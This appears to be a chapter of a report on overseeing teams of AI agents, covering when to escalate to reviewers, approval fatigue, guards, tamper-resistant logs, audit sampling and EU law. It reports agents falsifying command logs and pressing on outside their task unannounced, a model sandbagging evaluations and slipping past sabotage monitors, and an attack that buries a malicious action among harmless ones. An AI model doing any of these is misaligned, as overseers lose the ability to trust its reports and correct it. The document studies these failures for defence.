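The experiment did not test pure consent, in which the software proposes a strike and the operator confirms it. Cummings and Mitchell cite two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues that compared consent with veto for up to four aircraft. Consent gave the best performance and awareness in the first study, but there was no difference in the second. These results provide little evidence that either rule is better in general.

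### When a question is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help to choose between them for a particular change. The agent should ask if

p × L × c > a + w

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it goes ahead anyway, and c is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake. On the other side, a is the cost of her attention and w is the cost of waiting for her answer.

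Suppose a question costs $2 of the supervisor's time, she answers within a minute, and a waiting drone costs $1 a minute. Each of two possible plan changes has a 5% chance of being wrong, and she catches 80% of wrong ones. The reversible change gives plot 6 to another drone, and a mistake costs $10 to fix. The irreversible change drops plot 4, which the farmer will harvest this afternoon, and a mistake costs $400.

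| Change | Loss prevented by asking | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassign plot 6, link up | $0.40 | $3 | No |
| Drop plot 4, link up | $16 | $3 | Yes |
| Reassign plot 6, 20-minute gap | $1.20 | $22 | No |
| Drop plot 4, 20-minute gap, drone waits | $16 | $22 | No |
| Drop plot 4, 20-minute gap, drone photographs other plots first | $16 | $2 | Yes |

In the third row, the loss from a mistake rises from $10 to $30, because nobody can correct it for twenty minutes.

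In the fourth row, the calculation favours letting the drone make an irreversible decision alone once the wait exceeds 14 minutes, which is an uncomfortable result. The option in the last row is better because the drone can postpone that decision and do something useful in the meantime. If nobody has the authority to accept the possible loss, such as an injury, a fixed prohibition is better than assigning the loss a value in the calculation.

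Rough probabilities are enough. With the link up, it is worth asking about dropping plot 4 if the chance of a mistake is above about 1%, and about reassigning plot 6 only if the chance is above 38%. Most designers could tell whether a change is above or below its threshold.

The formula leaves out the cost of the reviewer refusing good changes. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the plans rejected 24% of the correct recommendations. If the drone supervisor refused good changes at the same rate and each such refusal cost $10, a question about plot 6 would cost about $2.30 more on average.

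A designer can also spare an agent from asking some questions by making its actions reversible. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. If a mistaken deletion would cost $400 without a backup but only $10 with one, the agent with a backup no longer needs to ask. This works only if somebody discovers the mistake while the backup still exists.

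### How more questions can make a system less safe

The 80% catch rate in the example is unlikely to stay constant through a long shift. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

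If people tire in this way, a question takes time to answer and also makes the supervisor more likely to miss mistakes in later ones. Suppose the drone supervisor is already past her capacity, and twenty questions about $400 decisions are still to come. One more question about plot 6 would lower her catch rate on each of them by two percentage points. That would add $8 to the expected losses, while asking about plot 6 would prevent a loss of only $0.40.

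Turan tested the model on 125 possible actions by coding agents and labelled 42 safe, 52 in need of approval, and 31 so dangerous that a guard should block them. Many were deliberately hard to judge, including harmless actions that looked alarming, such as deleting a folder that the project can rebuild, and disguised destructive commands. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran without review.

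| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds, at every reviewer capacity modelled. The study had no human subjects. Turan says the pattern follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and claims to show only the shape of the curve, not the actual level of safety.

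The 64% is a poor guide for real systems. Two-thirds of the actions Turan used were dangerous, whereas most commands in ordinary coding are harmless. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, so the best share would be different if the same questions were spread over a week. The table gives all missed actions equal weight, although elsewhere Turan treats letting through an action that should be blocked as ten times as bad as letting through one that only needed approval.

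In the simulation, an attacker can also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions, while with one that escalates 26%, it fails until there are about 100. Escalating fewer actions only delays the problem, because after about 250 harmless actions the attack succeeds about 80% of the time with either guard.

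Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, while the "cautious" one labeled only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a risk threshold always reflects somebody's tolerance for risk.

### What is known about approval fatigue in people

The strongest human evidence is Anthropic's test, in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their permission prompts. At that rate, asking about plot 4 would prevent a loss of $2.72 on average, slightly less than the $3 cost of asking. A supervisor who knows the farm and has more at stake would probably do better. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the overall result shows that people missed most of them, but not that they got worse with every prompt.

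Other evidence is less direct. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. These companies see how people use their products, but they also benefit if customers accept fewer prompts.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues connect such accounts with older research on attention. People tend to make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and don't easily switch to careful analysis mid-task. This research makes approval fatigue plausible, but it doesn't provide a curve to replace the one Turan assumed. Turan proposes measuring that curve with human reviewers and knows of no earlier measurement for agents' actions.

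Habit and tiredness may also need different remedies. If nearly every request is harmless, even a well-rested person can learn that "approve" is almost always the right answer. A break would help with tiredness, but probably not with this habit.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes both to the software and to the way organisations use it:

- **Written limits and automated checks.** The agent acts alone within set bounds, and software checks anything that needs no judgement, so fewer questions reach a person.
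- **Batch review.** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together.
- **Stops before serious steps.** The agent needs explicit verification before it takes a consequential path, and may have to offer several options instead of one recommendation.
- **Planted errors.** The organisation inserts known mistakes to see whether the reviewer catches them. A miss can lead to a break, a change of task or more training.
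- **Breaks, rotation and separate roles.** Nobody reviews for too long, and the reviewer is not someone who benefits if the work goes through.

Planted errors seem especially useful because they measure the catch rate, which the decision rule needs and most organisations don't know. But a small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 could have a true catch rate between about 19% and 64%. Planted errors also take up reviewers' attention, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse the results to judge staff performance.

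Batch review saves attention only if the changes can wait. It would suit the online shop, where a developer could see agent A's new price function and agent B's invoice page side by side before either went live, but not a drone that is about to leave the farm. Separate roles are hard to arrange for a developer who works alone.

Mitchell and colleagues draw these measures from research on other kinds of automation and do not test them together. They also note early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, so users might switch some of the measures off.

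### Who decides that an action is risky

One objection is that an agent cannot be trusted to judge the risk of its own actions, because if it wrongly thinks an action is safe, it will see no need to ask. The OpenAI agents in July 2026 had a different problem. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on without telling anyone.

The agent should therefore not be the only judge of when to ask. According to Bengio and colleagues, Singapore's framework for AI agents names four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. A separate program can check several of these without the agent's input. It can keep a list of commands that delete data, compare a drone's position with a map, or count how often an agent contacts a new server. High stakes are harder to check because somebody first has to say what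 is valuable.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a way to enforce such limits. A program sits between the agents and their tools, and it can allow an action, block it, remove sensitive content, or pause it for a human. In a prototype, Luo and Leon-Garcia deliberately showed agents tools that the agents had no permission to use. Over 75 runs of three example applications, the agents proposed 187 actions outside their permissions, and none went ahead.

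The test shows that the mechanism works in a prototype, but it provides little evidence about human review because a script approved every request. In one example, a system managing a supply chain paused for review an average of 9.3 times per run. A person with Turan's capacity of 25 reviews would start to tire during the third run.

Outside triggers also miss some cases. A fixed list can't include a danger that nobody thought of, and Luo and Leon-Garcia acknowledge that some limits require judgement, such as whether a message reveals confidential plans. A classifier can help with those, but it will sometimes be wrong. The agent may also detect a problem that no outside program does, such as an ambiguity in its instructions.

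An agent should be able to ask extra questions, but never to skip a required one. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, an agent's request for help goes to the program that coordinates the agents, which decides whether a person sees it. This saves people's attention, but if the coordinator is itself a language model, it could suppress a serious warning. For a few kinds of concern, it would be safer to let agents contact a person directly.

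Bengio and colleagues also want the controls for stopping an agent to work outside its reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. For drones and rovers, at least part of those controls has to be on board, because a check that runs on the supervisor's computer cannot stop the machine during a gap in contact.

They also recommend relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This is reasonable, but reliability takes longer to prove than it might seem. To be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of decisions like dropping plot 4 are wrong, the supervisor would need to see roughly 320 in a row without a mistake. Somebody would have to check each one properly, so approvals from a reviewer who accepts almost everything would not count.

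## Checking afterwards what the agents did

Agents can earn more freedom only if somebody checks how they used the freedom they already had. An audit does this afterwards, and it depends first on what the agents recorded at the time.

### What a record of a plan change must hold

Published descriptions of AI agents more often explain how the agents' actions are recorded than what the agents are authorized to do. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described logs or other traces of the agents' actions, but only 17 clearly described the limits of the agents' authority. One person did most of the classification, and the counts measure documentation rather than practice, since companies may have controls they don't publish. The gap still matters because a reviewer can't tell from a list of actions alone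 whether an agent had permission to take them.

To review a plan change, an auditor needs seven items. For the change at minute 7 of the farm survey, with invented version numbers and battery levels, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan version | Assignment 4, under task list 1 (all ten plots) |
| Version it replaced | Assignment 3, which the supervisor approved before take-off |
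| Trigger | B's battery reached the 20% reserve at minute 7, during work on plot 6 |
| Information available | Headwind near plot 6. A's battery at 80%, C's at 79%. No contact with the supervisor since minute 2 |
| Authority | Plan limits, rule 1: any drone may take any plot. The supervisor approved this rule before take-off |
| Agents informed | A, B and C confirmed at minute 7. The supervisor learned of the change at minute 20 |
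| Actions taken under it | B flew home. C photographed plot 7 (minutes 15 to 20). A photographed plot 6 (minutes 20 to 25) |

The fourth item helps keep auditors from judging a decision by information that arrived later. If the farmer had telephoned at minute 10 about people in plot 7, an auditor might call C's flight reckless. But the auditor could see from the record that the drones had decided three minutes before the call and had no contact with the supervisor until minute 20. The problem would have been the gap in contact, which a better planner would not have fixed.

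The last item is still empty when the plan changes. Each drone therefore has to attach the version number to everything it does under the new plan, so that software can collect the actions later.

For agents built on language models, Bengio and colleagues also want logs to include the plans an agent rejected. This would help with the drones too. They could have given both plots to C, which would have finished at the same minute but landed with less battery. A reviewer who sees that option can judge the choice as well as the result. When several agents work together, Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent.

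The record also has to be protected against tampering. One common method stores with each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If an outsider keeps a copy of the latest code, later changes to earlier entries can be detected because the codes no longer match. This doesn't help if an entry was false when it was written, as when some of OpenAI's agents falsified their command logs in July 2026. The program that carries out a command should therefore write the log, rather than the agent that requested it.

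### Which event came first

Suppose B's log shows B giving up plots 6 and 7 at 7:10 (minutes and seconds), and C's log shows C claiming plot 7 at 7:05. If each clock can be wrong by up to five seconds, either event could have come first, so the auditor can't tell whether C took the plot while it still belonged to B, which would be a software fault. The auditor can be sure of the order only if the recorded times are more than ten seconds apart.

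Where clocks drift more than those of MARBLE's robots did, agents can use a logical clock, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978. It counts events instead of seconds:

1. Each drone adds one to its own counter at every event it logs, including sending a message.
2. Every message carries the sender's counter.
3. A drone that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of the two numbers.

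An event that could have caused another always has the lower number. All counters in the table start at zero. The last column shows a later extension, the vector clock, in which each drone keeps the latest count it has for every drone.

| Event | Drone's own clock | Lamport number | Vector clock (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gives up plots 6 and 7 and tells the others | 7:10 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
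| B turns for home | 7:12 | 2 | (0, 2, 0) |
| C receives B's message | 7:04 | 2 | (0, 1, 1) |
| C claims plot 7 | 7:05 | 3 | (0, 1, 2) |
| A receives B's message | 7:11 | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| A claims plot 6 | 7:13 | 3 | (2, 1, 0) |

C can't have received the message before B sent it, so C claimed the plot after B gave it up. C followed the rules, and its clock was at least six seconds behind B's.

A lower Lamport number doesn't prove that one event could have influenced another. B's turn for home has a 2 and A's claim has a 3, but A had received no message about the turn. The auditor can settle such cases with the vector clock, because one event could have influenced another only if none of its counts is higher than the other's. B's turn has a higher count for B than A's claim does, so it could not have influenced the claim. The claims by A and C each have a count higher than the other's, so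 neither drone knew of the other's claim. If both had claimed plot 7, the auditor could tell that neither had ignored the other's claim.

Logical clocks show what could have influenced a decision, but not what did. They also cover only messages that carry the clock's counter. Counters in OpenAI's collaboration tool, for example, would have missed the agents' own message board. Logs still need ordinary timestamps, because a counter can't show how old a battery reading was.

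### How many revisions to review

A company whose drones revise their plans 10,000 times in a season can't have a person study every change, but it can have someone review a random sample. If 1% of revisions are bad, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is about 0.99ⁿ, so the company has to review 299 revisions for a 95% chance of including at least one bad one.

Including a bad revision is not the same as recognising it. If p is the share of bad revisions and c is the chance that the reviewer recognises one, the number of reviews needed is

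n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × c)

or roughly 3 divided by p × c. The last row below uses the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

| Reviewer recognises | Reviews needed if 1% are bad | Reviews needed if 0.1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Every bad revision | 299 | 2,995 |
| Half | 598 | 5,990 |
| 39% | 767 | 7,680 |

The formula assumes that the reviewer misses bad revisions at random. If she recognises every dropped plot but never notices an optimistic battery forecast, she won't find a bad forecast in 598 reviews, or even in 5,980.

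Risk-weighted sampling gives dangerous changes a higher chance of review, which makes better use of the reviewer's time. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 revisions dropped a plot or brought a drone close to its battery reserve, and 40 of these were bad. Another 60 bad revisions were among the 9,800 routine ones. A random sample of 300 would include three bad revisions on average. If the reviewer instead looked at all 200 risky revisions and 100 random routine ones, she would see all 40 bad risky ones and have about a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the 60 bad routine ones.

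The company still needs the routine sample, because the definition of "risky" may be wrong, and in this example most of the bad revisions are in the routine group. The company reviewed only one in 98 routine revisions, so to estimate the overall rate it has to count each bad one it finds there as 98. If it found one, it would estimate 138 bad revisions in total, and if it found none, it would estimate 40, when the true number is 100. The method is therefore much better for finding serious mistakes than for measuring how common mistakes are.

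A random sample is likely to miss a rare fault. If a fault affected only one revision in the whole season, a sample of 299 revisions would have a 3% chance of including it.

Faults that involve two agents are even harder to catch. In the online shop example, agent A's new price function and agent B's invoice page each looked fine alone. If a reviewer samples 3% of changes, the chance that both are in the sample is about 0.09%, and even then she may not connect them. Sampling whole missions is better, as is pulling every record that shares a plan version or a file with the one under review. The reviewer can use the list of agents informed to see whose logs to open next.

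### Rules, models and people as reviewers

Software can check every revision against fixed limits. For the drones, it could confirm that each plot was assigned to exactly one drone, that each drone stayed on the farm, and that each landed with the battery charge it had forecast. Another language model can look for problems that no rule covers, and a person can judge whether the rules made sense.

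The closest recent measurements come from tests in which the check happened before or during the work:

| Check | Result | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype stopped all 187 actions outside the agents' permissions | Harm that breaks no written rule |
| Another model | Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of planted dangerous commands | Mistakes it shares with the agent's model |
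| People approving commands as they work | Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the same commands | Habit and fatigue |
| People checking code | Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left 61% of silent defects unfixed | Faults they don't test for |

Only the second and third rows come from the same test, so the table doesn't rank all four. An auditor also has more time than someone answering a prompt and may already know that something went wrong, which should make human review more effective.

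False alarms matter as well as misses. Suppose a model reviews all 10,000 revisions, recognises 89 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 584 revisions, including 495 false alarms. A person could check that many, but 11 bad revisions would remain among the 9,416 that the model passed. The person would have to sample more than 2,000 of those for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 11. Sampling some of them is still worthwhile, because otherwise nobody would learn what kind of fault the model overlooks.

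A second model is also less independent than it may seem. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checker can share the agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, context and goal, and that even a different model may rely on the same incomplete record. A human reviewer has a similar problem if she reads only the agent's own summary. Only four of the 63 documents Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly described an independent checker. They want developers to publish who or what does the checking, what evidence the checker gets, how it differs from the evidence the agent used, and what happens when a check fails.

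### When written reasoning reveals less

METR's evidence of what OpenAI's agents knew in July came from their chains of thought, but that kind of evidence may become less reliable. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

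OpenAI adds that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. So the results don't show that Astra conceals its aims in normal use.

How much an auditor can conclude from a clean transcript depends on how often an agent's reasoning reveals knowing violations. Suppose one in ten suspicious runs is a knowing violation, and innocent runs never look incriminating. If the reasoning reveals 90% of violations, a clean transcript leaves about a 1% chance that the agent knew it was breaking the rules. If it reveals only half, the chance is about 5%. An open admission is equally strong evidence of a violation in both cases.

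Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which can pass data through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Auditors can already use evidence that the agent didn't write, such as server logs, messages to other agents and the actual changes to files. Zhu and Cai reserve the word "verifiable" for results that people can check in this way. Such evidence establishes what happened better than why it happened. For conventional planners, such as those on CADRE's rovers, auditors can often also rerun the software with the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the same plan, whereas a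 language model may give a different answer each time.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make logs and human oversight compulsory for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Three articles matter most here:

- **Article 12, on logs.** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text of the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use.
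- **Article 14, on oversight.** Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- **Article 26, on deployers**, the organisations that use the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out that they must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

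Providers must keep the logs under their own control too, according to the copy of the Act in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

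The three articles will probably not apply directly to most of the machines in the earlier cases. Drones and road vehicles have their own sector laws, and EU lawmakers intend to add the Act's requirements to those laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to the same arrangement and requires the Commission to have matching rules in force by 2 August 2028. A coding agent is high-risk only if somebody uses it for a purpose listed in the Act.

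Even where Article 12 applies, it sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A company running a team of agents could probably comply with separate logs that don't record which plan replaced which. Six months of logs is also short for catching rare faults. A team that makes one revision a day would have about 182 on file, and if 1% of revisions are bad, a perfect review of all 182 would have only an 84% chance of finding a bad one.

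### When nobody can undo the action

Shi and DiFranzo distinguish recovery from trying again. If an agent has sent a message to the wrong person, restoring its files doesn't recall the message, and repeating the task may make matters worse. Only two of their 63 documents clearly described a way to recover from an agent's action.

An early audit can often find mistakes while somebody can still correct them. If a drone skips plot 4 on the day of the harvest, an automatic check at minute 20 could find the gap in time for another flight, whereas a monthly review could only confirm that the photographs don't exist. Records should therefore include the deadline for correcting each action, so that reviewers can start with the most urgent.

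After the deadline, the company can still look for the same fault elsewhere. If the planner dropped plot 4 because it misread the wind, a search for the same trigger and software version might find other farms where the planner dropped a plot but the crop is still standing. The company can then correct the planner, or narrow the plan limits until it has done so. The need for such searches is a good reason to record triggers in a standard form rather than as free text.

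Some losses call for compensation. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a non-refundable ticket, where a company may have to pay because it can't reverse the purchase. The farmer could claim for the missing photographs, since he ordered the survey and knows whom to ask. The people working in plot 7 would find it harder to complain about C's pictures of them, because they never dealt with the company and can't see its logs. Shi and DiFranzo want people in this position to get notice of the action, a reference number, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to request a review of the action. If the reference number led to the record for assignment 4, the company could find the right pictures, delete them and explain why the drone was there.
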